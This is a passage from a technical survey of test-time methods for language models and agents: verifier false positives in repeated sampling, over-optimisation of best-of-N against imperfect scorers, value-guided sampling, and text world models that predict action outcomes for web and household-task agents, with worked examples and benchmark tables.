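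One likely reason is that reasoning models already check their work while solving, which leaves little for a second pass by the same model to catch. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the answers from Qwen3 and 73% of those from DeepSeek's models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. All of these models are well behind today's best, but the advice to use a judge that makes different mistakes from the solver probably still holds.

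### The ceiling set by false positives

Suppose 10% of a model's samples are correct, and the verifier accepts all of these along with 5% of the wrong ones. Of 1,000 samples, it accepts 100 that are correct and 45 that are wrong. A user who picks an accepted answer at random has a 69% chance (100/145) of getting a correct one. Drawing more samples produces more accepted answers in the same proportion, so accuracy can't exceed 69% however many samples the user draws.

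Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula for any number of samples. Let $p$ be the chance that a sample is correct, $t$ the chance that the verifier accepts a correct answer, and $f$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The verifier accepts a share $s=tp+f(1-p)$ of all samples, and

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{tp}{s}\,\Big(1-(1-s)^N\Big).$$

The first factor is the verifier's *precision*, the share of accepted answers that are correct, which does not depend on $N$. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, which quickly approaches 1 as $N$ grows.

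| Samples | Success with a perfect verifier | Success with 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 34% | 32% |
| 16 | 81% | 63% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 69% |

The flaw hardly shows with four samples, so a trial with few samples can make a verifier look much better than it will be with many.

The odds that an accepted answer is correct are $\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{t}{f}$, which sets the ceiling. In the example, the verifier multiplies odds of 1 to 9 by 20. If only 1% of samples are correct, the same verifier turns odds of 1 to 99 into 20 to 99, and the ceiling drops to 17%. Repeated sampling is most useful on problems the model rarely solves, but false positives also do the most damage there. A ceiling of 95% with $p=10\%$ would require a false-positive rate below 0.6%.

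Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) drew attention to this limit in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using two sets of short programming problems with incomplete tests. They concluded that no amount of resampling lets a weak model match one attempt by a sufficiently strong one. They also found that when a wrong submission carries a penalty, the best number of attempts is often below ten.

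A small example shows why the best number of attempts can be so low. Suppose half the problems have $p=0.5$ and half have $p=0.01$, with the same verifier as before. A correct submission scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point, and submitting nothing scores 0. The average score per problem is 0.22 with one attempt and 0.36 with four. After that, more attempts add little on the easy problems, while on the hard ones the verifier accepts more answers, most of them wrong. With 20 attempts, the average falls back to 0.22.

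### Asking the judge again

One remedy for a judge's errors is to ask it several times and take the majority verdict. This works if the errors are independent, but often they aren't. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges.

Majority voting reinforces the judge's most common verdict on each answer, whether right or wrong. Suppose the judge accepts each correct answer in 90% of calls. A tenth of the wrong answers are persuasive, and the judge accepts each of these in 80% of calls. It never accepts the other wrong answers. With a majority vote over three calls, the acceptance rate for correct answers rises from 90% to 97.2%, a factor of 1.08. For wrong answers it rises from 8% to 8.96%, a factor of 1.12. If 10% of samples are correct, the ceiling falls from 55.6% to 54.7%, because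 the rate for wrong answers grew by the larger factor. Iyengar proves that, in general, which factor is larger determines whether the ceiling rises or falls. In his data, extra calls to real judges lowered the ceiling on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

Published figures for verifiers can also overstate how well they choose between candidates for the same problem. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, one verifier ranked a correct fix above a wrong one 79% of the time when the comparisons included fixes for different bugs, partly because it could tell easy bugs from hard ones. Selection requires comparing fixes for the same bug, and on those comparisons the figure was 75%.

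In Iyengar's tests, every fixed rule he tried for dividing a budget between sampling and checking, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 percentage points in some setting. Choosing the split after estimating $p$, $t$ and $f$ from a small labelled trial came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight. A team with a few dozen labelled problems should probably do the same before paying for thousands of samples.

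### Over-optimisation

More samples eventually stop helping with a yes-or-no verifier, and they can make the result worse when best-of-N uses a numerical score. The top-scoring answer may be very good, or its score may be far too high, and the latter becomes more likely as N grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the *winner's curse* at auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

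Suppose a scorer scores 999 out of 1,000 answers exactly right, and those scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. It gives the remaining answer the top score, even though that answer is worthless.

| N | Chance of returning a fluke | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.90 |
| 31 | 3% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

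The average *score* of the returned answer rises with every row of the table, so a developer who tracked only the scores would think the answers were steadily improving. A standard accuracy check wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the scorer's mean squared error on ordinary samples is only 0.001.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how bad this can get in general. They compare the returned answer with what some better policy $\pi^*$ would have given. Let $\varepsilon$ be the scorer's root-mean-square error on the model's ordinary answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $C$ measure how little probability the model gives to the answers $\pi^*$ would choose. (If $\pi^*$ simply draws from the model's correct answers, and these have total probability $p$, then $C=1/p$.) Leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of $\pi^*$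 by at most

$$\frac{C}{N}+\varepsilon\sqrt{N}.$$

The first term, the risk of never drawing a good answer, shrinks with $N$, while the second, the harm from overrated answers, grows. The best compromise is around $N=(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, which leaves a shortfall of about $C^{1/3}\varepsilon^{2/3}$. Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case the shortfall of best-of-N scales no better than $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the lower limit for any method is about $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$. With $C=16$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the best-of-N shortfall is about 0.12 and the limit is about 0.04.

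The trouble with best-of-N is that one number does two jobs. Raising N widens the search, but it also increases trust in the scorer, since an answer can become up to N times as likely as before. Their alternative, *inference-time pessimism*, separates the two. It aims for the policy

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y)=\pi(y)\,\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $\hat r$ is the score, the developer picks $\beta$, and $\lambda$ is whatever cutoff makes the probabilities add up to one. Answers scoring below the cutoff disappear. Above it, the weight grows in a straight line with the score, not exponentially as in the KL-regularised update, so no answer becomes more than about $1/\beta$ times as likely. In the example above, a cap of 30 would limit flukes to about 3% of answers at any budget.

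To draw from this policy, the procedure samples N answers and uses their scores to estimate $\lambda$. It then goes through the answers one by one, accepting each with probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first it accepts. With the right $\beta$, the procedure reaches the $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$ limit up to a constant, and the guarantee does not weaken as N grows.

The experiments support the theory only in part. With 8,192 samples per question from Phi-3-Mini, a small 2024 model, the changes in accuracy over a single sample on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, were these:

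| Reward model (parameters) | Best-of-N | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Pessimism prevented a loss with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the better ones. The comparison also favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues report its results at the best $\beta$ for each case but keep N fixed at 8,192 for best-of-N. Their theory predicts that a well-chosen N comes close to the optimum specifically on tasks where answers are only right or wrong.

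### Expected reward or win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, replied that this analysis judges best-of-N by the wrong aim. (Adam Block is an author of both papers.) Huang and colleagues aim for high *expected reward*, which depends on the size of each gain or loss. But for chat or creative writing, raters only say which of two answers they prefer, not by how much, so the natural measure is the win rate against an ordinary sample.

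Maximizing win rate can conflict with maximizing expected reward. For example, a policy might give slightly better answers than usual 99% of the time, worth +0.5 each, and disastrous answers the other 1%, worth −100 each. It would win 99% of comparisons with ordinary answers worth 0, but its expected reward would be about −0.5. The worst cases behind Huang and colleagues' lower bound depend on similarly rare answers, whose rewards are very different from the scorer's predictions but which hardly affect the win rate. The two aims agree when answers are only right or wrong.

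For win rate, the relevant error is $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, the chance that the scorer picks the wrong winner between two ordinary samples. Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-N falls short by at most about $N\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, plus a term that accounts for good answers not yet drawn and shrinks as N grows. They also prove that, with a well-chosen N, best-of-N is within a logarithmic factor of the best that any method limited to sampling and scoring can do. Pessimism can do arbitrarily worse on win rate than the method they propose.

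The results are compatible, and which one applies depends on the task. Win rate is a reasonable way to choose between drafts of an email, but for an agent that might delete a database, the size of the rare loss matters more.

According to both papers, best-of-N degrades if N is too large. Sriraman and Block's fix is simpler than pessimism. It returns a random answer from the top $1/M$ of the samples by score, though the developer still has to choose $M$. With $M=30$ and 3,000 samples, the answer is one of the top 100. In the fluke example, average quality then stays at about 0.95 however many samples one draws, slightly above the peak for best-of-N.

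### Finding the peak

Khalaf and colleagues studied how to choose such settings and proved that, under fairly general conditions, expected true quality either moves in one direction as N grows or changes direction exactly once. They call this the "inevitability of reward hacking", which is too strong, because the theorem also allows quality to keep rising. The result is useful in practice because a single peak is easy to find.

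Their method, HedgeTune, requires a set of answers with both the scorer's rating and a trusted one, perhaps from human markers or a much larger model. It converts the scorer's ratings to percentiles $u$, looks up the true quality $q(u)$ at each, and solves for the N at which one more sample would neither help nor hurt:

$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,(1+N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du=0.$$

In the fluke example, the solution is $N\approx31$. The same approach can set the temperature in soft best-of-N, or the average number of samples in *Best-of-Poisson*, which draws N at random before each question. This randomness makes the result almost identical to the exponential tilt. If scores are spread evenly, the difference in KL divergence is below 0.007 nats.

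Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the scorer wrong about only the top 5%. With about 50 or more samples, soft best-of-N with a tuned temperature achieved a true reward 10% higher than plain best-of-N. In a second test, they trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, which they treated as the true reward, and in some runs they reversed a quarter of the labels. True quality peaked and then fell in several runs, and tuning recovered the peak. A few of the reward models were so poor that the best setting was not to select at all.

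### Errors that build up step by step

A score for partial answers allows finer control because the model can use it at every step. If $\hat V$ were exact, the model could multiply the probability of each possible next step by the value of the text it leads to, rescale, and sample. Rohatgi and colleagues show that this reproduces the target policy exactly. If the final score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the target policy is the model's distribution restricted to correct answers.

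Small errors in $\hat V$ can spoil step-by-step sampling over a long answer. In one of their examples, a model writes strings of a, b and c at random, and a string is correct if it contains no c. Suppose $\hat V$ overrates any text ending in a by 10%. Step-by-step sampling then chooses a with probability 0.524 instead of 0.5. Over 10,000 letters it writes about 5,240 a's, while the target policy would write 5,000, give or take 50, so the two hardly ever produce similar strings. In another example, the value model is right but always one step late. Its score for a new step contains no information about that step, so sampling with it is no better than using no scores.

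A late score is still useful to a procedure that can go back. Rohatgi and colleagues propose *VGB*, which moves at random through the tree of partial answers and can erase as well as write. At each point the chance of writing a particular next step is proportional to that step's probability under the model times the value of the resulting text. The chance of erasing the latest step is proportional to the value of the current text. (Half the time the procedure stays put, a technical device that makes it settle down.)

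VGB's rule is equivalent to following links in the tree in proportion to their weights, where a link's weight is the model's probability of the longer of the two texts it joins, times $\hat V$ of that text. A random walk of this kind ends up visiting each point in proportion to the total weight of its links. A complete answer has only one link, whose weight is the model's probability of that answer times its final score. Among complete answers, the walk therefore settles on the target policy even if the values along the way are wrong, and those errors affect only how long it takes.

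The guarantee requires exact scores for complete answers and values that are never wrong by more than a fixed factor. For an answer of $H$ steps, the walk takes on the order of $H^3$ moves to produce a complete answer, which a refinement reduces to $H^2$. Sampling whole answers until one is correct can take exponentially long, so this is a large improvement, but for a thousand tokens even $H^2$ is a million moves. VGB is more practical if each step is a block of text rather than a single token. When the values are accurate only on average, VGB is still guaranteed, more weakly, to give most good answers a reasonable probability, and best-of-N can then select among them.

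The tests of VGB so far are small. On bracket-matching strings of 32 symbols, no setting of the standard methods beat VGB on both accuracy and variety. When a half-billion-parameter model wrote test cases for Python functions, VGB came closer than step-by-step sampling to the correct distribution of lengths (an error of 70 against 92), with no clear difference on the other measures. VGB usually required more computation. These experiments do not show that it helps a strong model with long reasoning.

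### Teaching a value model without labels

Fitting values to rollouts requires a final score for every rollout. On a shopping site or in an office system, there may be no automatic way to produce that score, and paying people to label outcomes can cost thousands of dollars. *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search* (Mendes and Ritter, 2025) trains a value model without labels, using a method called *Self-Taught Lookahead*.

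The method starts from an ordinary language model that rates states when prompted. In each state $s$, a policy model proposes several actions, the environment returns the state $s'$ that follows each one, and the value model rates those. The best of these ratings becomes the new target for $s$:

$$y(s)=\gamma\,\max_a V(s'),$$

where the discount $\gamma$ makes distant rewards count for less. This is the standard update of value iteration, a classical planning method, except that no true reward enters it. The new information comes from the environment. A model may not know whether the X on a web page closes a pop-up or abandons the whole order, but after the click the answer is on the screen.

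The value model then trains on target text that states the best action, describes the state that followed, gives the reason for that state's rating, and ends with the number $y(s)$. When it later rates a new state, it first writes out an imagined step of the same kind.

Mendes and Ritter tested this on WebShop, a simulated shop in which an agent has to find and buy an item that fits a description. They collected about 1,500 training examples from 50 tasks and used them to train Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-3.5 proposed actions, and the agent always took the one whose result the value model rated highest. On 500 new tasks the results were:

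| Value model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 26.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with Self-Taught Lookahead | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 40.6% |

When GPT-4o proposed the actions and the trained model scored them, the agent completed 40.6% of tasks, about the same as the 40.8% it completed when GPT-4o did both. Human experts completed 59.6%. AgentQ, a system trained on true rewards, completed 50.5%, so labels still help when they are available.

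Most of the gain came from the written reasons. In a separate comparison, the untrained model completed 30% of tasks, training on the numbers alone raised this to 34%, and training on the full text raised it to 42%. The method was also 37 times cheaper to run than LATS, an earlier tree search that relies on true rewards. It completed 46% of the 50 tasks that both methods ran on, while LATS completed 38%, a difference of only four tasks.

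The target itself can be too high because it is the highest of several uncertain ratings, a bias known as the winner's curse. If three actions are all worth 0.5 and each rating is off by 0.1 in either direction with equal chance, the maximum averages 0.575. Without a true reward to correct such errors, repeated training could spread them from state to state. Further rounds of training on WebShop brought no improvement, which Mendes and Ritter attribute to the difficulty of imagining more than one step ahead on real pages. They also ran four rounds on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which players combine four numbers to make 24. Results on puzzles not used in training fell and then rose, ending level with or above those obtained with GPT-4o as the value model.

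## Predicting what an action will lead to

A finished solution to a maths problem contains everything a scorer needs, but an agent's next command usually doesn't. Whether clicking "Continue" on a booking site helps depends on the page that follows, which might ask for a seat preference or charge a credit card. If $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$ in state $s$, and $r$ is any immediate reward, then

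$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r+V^\pi(s')\;\big|\;s,a\,\big].$$

To estimate $Q$, a scorer therefore needs $s'$, or a good guess at it. *Web Agents with World Models* (Chae, Kim et al., 2024) measured how much knowing $s'$ helps on WebArena, a set of test websites that researchers host themselves. When GPT-4o saw only the current page, it picked the right action from ten candidates 53% of the time. When it also saw the page each action led to, its accuracy rose to 73%.

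### Four sources of consequences

An agent can find out what an action does by taking it and then going back. On websites this is slow, because the back button doesn't undo changes the site has stored. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports timings for a tree-search agent that returns to an earlier page by resetting the whole site and replaying every action that led there. On a self-hosted site for classified ads, it took 9.9 steps and 749 seconds per task, compared with 3.4 steps and 68 seconds for an agent without search. This method shows the agent the exact consequences of an action, but a live website can't be reset, so trying out "Place order" in a real shop places a real order.

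An agent can avoid both problems by trying actions in a copy of the environment. In a text game, or a software project on the developer's own machine, a program can copy the current state and try each action in a separate copy. The original doesn't change, so the agent can safely try even deleting a file. But some environments can't be copied this way, such as an airline's booking system that the agent accesses from outside.

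If the environment follows fixed rules, a language model can write a program that computes the next state. Each step then takes almost no computation, and the same action in the same state always gives the same result. But each environment needs a new program, and a mistaken rule gives the wrong answer every time it applies.

The remaining source of predictions is a language model that is given the current state and a proposed action and predicts what would follow. This works wherever text can describe the situation and doesn't require acting in the environment, but the predictions may be wrong.

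| Source of the next state | Cost per candidate action | Accuracy | Irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment with resets | A real action, then a reset and a replay | Exact | Unsafe unless the reset undoes everything |
| Copy or sandbox | A real action, plus making the copy | Exact if the copy is faithful | Safe to try |
| Simulator written as code | Almost nothing once written | Exact if the rules are right | Safe to try |
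| Language model | The tokens of one prediction | From under 50% to over 99% | Safe to imagine, but a wrong prediction may approve one |

In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared trying actions in a copy of the environment with predicting their results using a language model. They used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. At each step the policy sampled four actions, and a value model rated the state each would lead to. The agent completed 70.4% of tasks when the copy supplied the true next states and 66.4% when the language model predicted them. With a simple majority vote among the four actions, it completed 56.9%, so the predictions kept about 70% of the copy's gain over voting.

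### One lookahead decision

WebDreamer, Gu and colleagues' system, makes every decision on a website by predicting in words what its possible actions would lead to. In one example, an agent is looking for a disk in an online shop.

First, GPT-4o reads a screenshot and proposes several actions. In response to a second prompt, it drops any that do not seem worth simulating. The three that remain are clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into a text box. GPT-4o then writes a short description of how each action would change the page.

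Another prompt rates each imagined outcome as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). WebDreamer simulates and rates each action several times and averages the ratings, because a single prediction may be a fluke. "Electronics" gets the highest average, 0.8 (for example, from three ratings of 1 and two of 0.5), so the agent clicks it, reads the real page that appears and plans again from there. Engineers call this method of planning a short way ahead, taking only the first action and then replanning from the actual result *model predictive control*.

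With three actions, three simulations of each and one rating per simulation, choosing a single click takes 20 model calls: one to propose actions, one to filter them, nine to predict their outcomes and nine to rate those outcomes.

Gu and colleagues tested WebDreamer on 233 tasks on VisualWebArena's self-hosted sites and on two sets of about 100 tasks on live websites. The agent used GPT-4o throughout, while the prediction model varied. The figures are percentages of tasks completed.

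| Method | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web (live) | Mind2Web-Live (live) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lookahead | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| Tree search with resets | 26.2 | not feasible | not feasible |
| WebDreamer, GPT-4o predicting | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| WebDreamer, Qwen2-VL-7B predicting | 17.2 | 31.0 | 19.2 |
| WebDreamer, Dreamer-7B predicting | 21.9 | 35.0 | 24.0 |

The rise from 26.0% to 37.0% on Online-Mind2Web is a difference of 11 tasks out of 100. An automatic grader that agrees with people 85% of the time marked the tasks, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. But scores rose on all three benchmarks when GPT-4o made the predictions. On the classified-ads site, WebDreamer took 184 seconds per task, a quarter as long as tree search but 2.7 times as long as acting without lookahead.

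### RAP

Using one language model as both policy and world model goes back to RAP ("Reasoning via Planning"), published a year and a half earlier. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) tested it on Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the player rearranges blocks into given stacks.

In puzzles about rearranging blocks, RAP uses one prompt to have the model judge how likely each legal move is and another to have it predict what a move, such as picking up the orange block, would change. A program then adds the new facts to the description of the blocks and removes those that no longer hold. RAP explores sequences of imagined moves with Monte Carlo tree search, and rewards each move for its probability under the model and for the number of goal conditions the new state meets. Writing out the state also makes later moves easier to judge, because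 the model can work from the current arrangement without considering how it arose.

Using RAP with 20 rounds of search, LLaMA-33B solved all the puzzles that take two moves, 88% of those that take four and 42% of those that take six. When it wrote out a plan directly, it solved 17%, 2% and none of the same three groups, and allowing ten plans per puzzle barely helped. GPT-4, a much stronger model, solved 50%, 63% and 40% by writing plans directly. But RAP used ordinary code to list the legal moves and check the goal conditions, and the models writing plans directly didn't have that help, so the improvement can't all be credited to the world model.

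### How to build a text world model

The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a *text world model* as anything that takes a state and an action and returns a text describing the next state. The simplest way to get one is to prompt an existing language model, as RAP and WebDreamer do. The accuracy of the predictions then depends on what the model already knows about the environment. In 2024, Chae and colleagues asked four leading models to tell the true next web page from a similar page in the same session. On average, the models chose correctly 55% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

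Fine-tuning can do much better. The developer records many triples of state, action and next state, and trains a model to predict the next state from the other two. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, did this in five text environments and counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the real response exactly:

| Environment | Best prompted model, with three examples | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B |
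|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 77% | 99.9% |
| ScienceWorld (school experiments) | 73% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49% | 70.6% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 66% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench (calls to software tools) | 0% | 48.9% |

Exact matching counts a correct prediction as wrong if it is worded differently, which probably hurts the prompted models most. In the first three environments, accuracy levelled off after about 20,000 recorded sessions, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters was nearly as good as larger ones. On StableToolBench, accuracy was still rising at 160,000 examples.

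The figures near 99% also depend on what information the world model is given. For ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, it received a full description of the initial state, which can include the contents of closed drawers. The world model of Gao and colleagues received only what the agent had already observed. It exactly predicted 99.7% of the observations that followed from earlier ones, but only 26% of those that revealed new objects. A model can learn that opening a drawer reveals its contents even if it has no information about what a particular drawer contains.

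Predicting the whole next state is wasteful on web pages. In Chae and colleagues' data, a page takes about 4,000 tokens even in a simplified format, and a click on a menu may change only a few of them, so a model trained on whole pages mostly learns to copy the old page. They therefore train the world model in their system, WMA, only on the changes. A matching algorithm pairs the elements of the old and new pages and lists what the action added, deleted or updated. A language model turns the list into a short description, and Llama-3.1-8B learns to predict that description from the task, the current page and the action.

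On 200 WebArena tasks, an agent using this world model completed 22.0%, compared with 14.5% when the world model predicted whole pages instead of only the changes. On the full benchmark of 812 tasks, lookahead with WMA raised GPT-4o's success rate from 12.8% to 16.6%. Lookahead took 140 seconds per task, while tree search with resets took 748. Dreamer-7B, in the WebDreamer results above, also predicts only changes. Gu and colleagues trained it on 3.1 million examples from a program that clicked and typed on random websites.

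Descriptions of changes are less useful for planning several steps ahead, because the next action needs a complete page to act on. *DynaWeb* (2026) predicts the change and then applies it to the old page to produce a complete new one.

When a language model writes the world model as code, a program runs the code and returns any errors for the language model to fix. The survey describes *Code World Models* (Lehrach and colleagues, 2025), which turns the written rules of a game into a Python simulator and runs tree search on it. The method matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model at the time, on most of the games tested. TheoryCoder plans with abstract actions that have stated preconditions and effects, and uses Python functions to fill in the details of each action.

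Rules can also be written in plain language. The agent in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (Wang, Wu and Xu, 2025) starts without a game's rules, writes its own rulebook and revises it every five games. It uses the rulebook to predict, in words, the result of each possible move. Reinforcement learning also trains the underlying 4-billion-parameter model. The agent reached a 54% success rate on Minesweeper, compared with 26% for a model that had the true rules but no training. This comparison doesn't separate the effects of the rulebook and the training, but when the agent played without writing rules, its success rate stayed low.

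### How errors compound

Planning several steps ahead requires a world model to predict each state after the first from a state that it also predicted. If each prediction is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, and one mistake makes all later predictions useless, a rollout of $H$ steps is correct throughout with probability $p^H$.

| Accuracy per step | Intact after 5 steps | After 20 steps | After 50 steps |
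|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 80% | 33% | 1% | under 0.01% |

Many mistakes are harmless, so this is often too pessimistic. *From Word to World* had agents carry out whole tasks inside the fine-tuned world model, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. In TextWorld, the replays succeeded 92% as often as agents acting there directly, even though only 71% of single predictions matched exactly. This ratio was 96% in ALFWorld and 91% in ScienceWorld, but 67% in WebShop, where the world model couldn't reproduce the shop's varied search results. Supplying real search results at the start raised GPT-4o's ratio in WebShop from 56% to nearly 100%.

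Chae and colleagues examined 50 of WMA's faulty predictions and found that 42% described things that should not have been on the page, such as products the shop didn't sell. Another 26% misjudged how the page worked, such as by expecting a search to succeed with old text still in the box. Most of the rest were true but too vague to help.

This is probably why WebDreamer did best looking only one step ahead. With two or three steps, it still beat acting without lookahead, but by less. When GPT-4o simulated the later steps, it chose actions that seemed helpful but weren't available on the predicted page, so every candidate looked promising. Reading the real page after each action stops such errors from accumulating, though an agent that looks only one step ahead can miss problems that appear later.

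Ganapavarapu and Patel (2026), in *MCP-Cosmos*, tested agents that plan a whole series of tool calls in simulation and then carry it out without revising it. On 24 tasks, the best of these agents scored 61% for choosing the parameters of its calls, against 31% for an ordinary agent that reacted to each real result. But it scored lower for fulfilling the task, 33% against 47%, because it couldn't recover when reality differed from the plan. Simulation also used more tokens, with agents that had world models using up to 302,000 per task, compared with 49,000 for the ordinary agent.

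A more selective approach is to simulate only the actions the agent can't undo. Buying an item in WebShop ends the task, so *From Word to World* had agents use a world model to predict the result of a purchase and buy only if it predicted success. With up to four such checks per task, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4% to 33.9% and GPT-5's from 51.0% to 53.8%. More checks didn't always help. GPT-4-turbo improved from 17.7% to 33.3% with two checks but reached only 25.6% with 50. The world model will also sometimes predict success for the wrong purchase.

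### Training the policy and world model together

A world model learns from the states that some earlier policy visited, so it is less reliable when a different policy visits other states. In ScienceWorld, when the weaker GPT-4o-mini planned with a world model trained only on GPT-4o's sessions, its plans succeeded in the real environment only 49% as often as its ordinary play. Training the world model on sessions from four agents raised this to 81%. The same problem arises when reinforcement learning changes the policy while the world model stays fixed.

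*CoMAP* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) therefore trains the policy and the world model together. The policy drafts an action, the world model predicts the result, and the policy keeps or revises the draft. The world model then learns from the actual result. With Qwen3-4B as both policy and world model, average success over four benchmarks was 60.2%, compared with 51.5% for the best method with a fixed world model. With the larger Qwen3-8B, the averages were closer, at 72.1% and 69.5%. The much stronger GPT-5.4 averaged 67.8% without lookahead and 70.8% when prompted to predict each action's result first.

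CoMAP still runs the world model at every decision. Other methods teach the policy network itself to predict consequences, which requires no extra computation in use. Reinforcement learning already records what followed each action, but usually trains the model only on the actions. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, add a second loss for predicting the next observation from the same records:

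$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{WM}}.$$

The method, PaW, sets $\lambda$ to one minus the ratio of average reward to maximum reward, so prediction matters most on tasks the agent usually fails. It raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate on ALFWorld from 70.0% to 77.9%. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with a stronger algorithm improved only from 90.8% to 91.8%. *ECHO* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that type commands into a terminal, and computes both losses in a single pass through the network. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) found that training on actions alone, without a prediction loss, made a model worse at predicting terminal output.

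Much of what an environment returns, such as random identifiers, is not worth predicting. PaW replaces the usual loss for each token, $-\log p$, with $1-p$, so the model learns little from tokens it finds almost impossible to predict. *Model What Matters* (2026) uses the policy's next response to choose which parts of an observation to predict. In *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026), training on the information needed for the next decision raised the success rate by up to 6.3 percentage points compared with training on the whole next observation.

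The world model can also be a separate network. *ObsSpec* (2026) updates it alongside the policy on the same rollouts, so that its predictions stay accurate as the policy changes. WM-PPO, by Gao and colleagues, also uses the predictions to train the policy. For each action the policy samples, including those it doesn't take, the world model predicts the next state and a value model rates it. Training then favours the actions whose predicted next states are rated highest.

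These ratings are noisy. When Gao and colleagues compared pairs of actions by their true next states, the value model ranked only 57% of all pairs correctly, but 71% of pairs in the quarter with the widest gaps between ratings. WM-PPO therefore tries some alternative actions in the real environment and uses the outcomes to decide how far to trust a gap of a given size. With about as much real interaction as PPO, the standard algorithm it extends, WM-PPO reached a success rate of 87.5% on ALFWorld, compared with 63.5% for PPO, and 52.9% on ScienceWorld, compared with 39.3%. The strongest refinements of PPO did as well on ALFWorld, but WM-PPO beat the best of them by 6.5 points on ScienceWorld, where tasks often require several preparatory steps. After training, the policy acts without the world model.

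## Whether predicted outcomes improve the choice

WebDreamer completed more tasks on live websites than the same agent did without lookahead. Useful predictions may explain the difference, but turning lookahead off also removes the extra text about each action and the computation used to write it, and either of these might help even if the predictions were wrong.

Suppose an agent is looking for a watch that is in the left drawer with probability 0.6 and in the right drawer with probability 0.4, and it has time to open only one. If it opens the left drawer, it succeeds 60% of the time. If it could see into both drawers first, it would always succeed. A model that predicts the contents without seeing them can use only the same 60–40 probabilities. If the model always predicts the more likely location, the agent still succeeds 60% of the time. If the model samples a location from those probabilities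 and the agent opens that drawer, the success rate drops to $0.6^2+0.4^2=52\%$.

More generally, let $m$ be a note about the candidate actions. To an ideal chooser, one that already makes full use of everything it knows, the note is worth

$$\mathbb{E}_m\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[Q(s,a)\,|\,m]\Big]-\max_a \mathbb{E}[Q(s,a)].$$

If the chooser writes the note itself from the same history, $m$ contains no new evidence about $Q$ and the difference is zero. Real language models are not ideal choosers, so a note can also help by including an inference from the history that the model would otherwise have missed.

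### Changing only the note

*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) tested a WebDreamer-style planner and changed only the note that its scorer read about each action. The tests used ALFWorld, a household simulation where a typical task is to put a clean mug in the coffee machine.

Chen and Chen collected 1,590 decisions from 267 games. Each decision had four candidate actions: the one an exact planner would take, two others the agent could carry out, and one it couldn't, such as taking a mug from a counter it had already left. A planning program computed the shortest way to finish the task after each action, so they could grade every choice exactly. Choosing at random would be right about 26% of the time.

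The scorer read the task, the recent history, one candidate and its note, and rated the candidate from 1 to 9. The same model wrote the simulations and scored the candidates. The table gives accuracy without notes and the change, in percentage points, from adding each kind of note.

| Note about each action | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
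| Filler text of the same length as a simulation | −1.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| The action's purpose, with no prediction | +1.9 | +1.0 | +1.8 |
| The model's own simulation | −1.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
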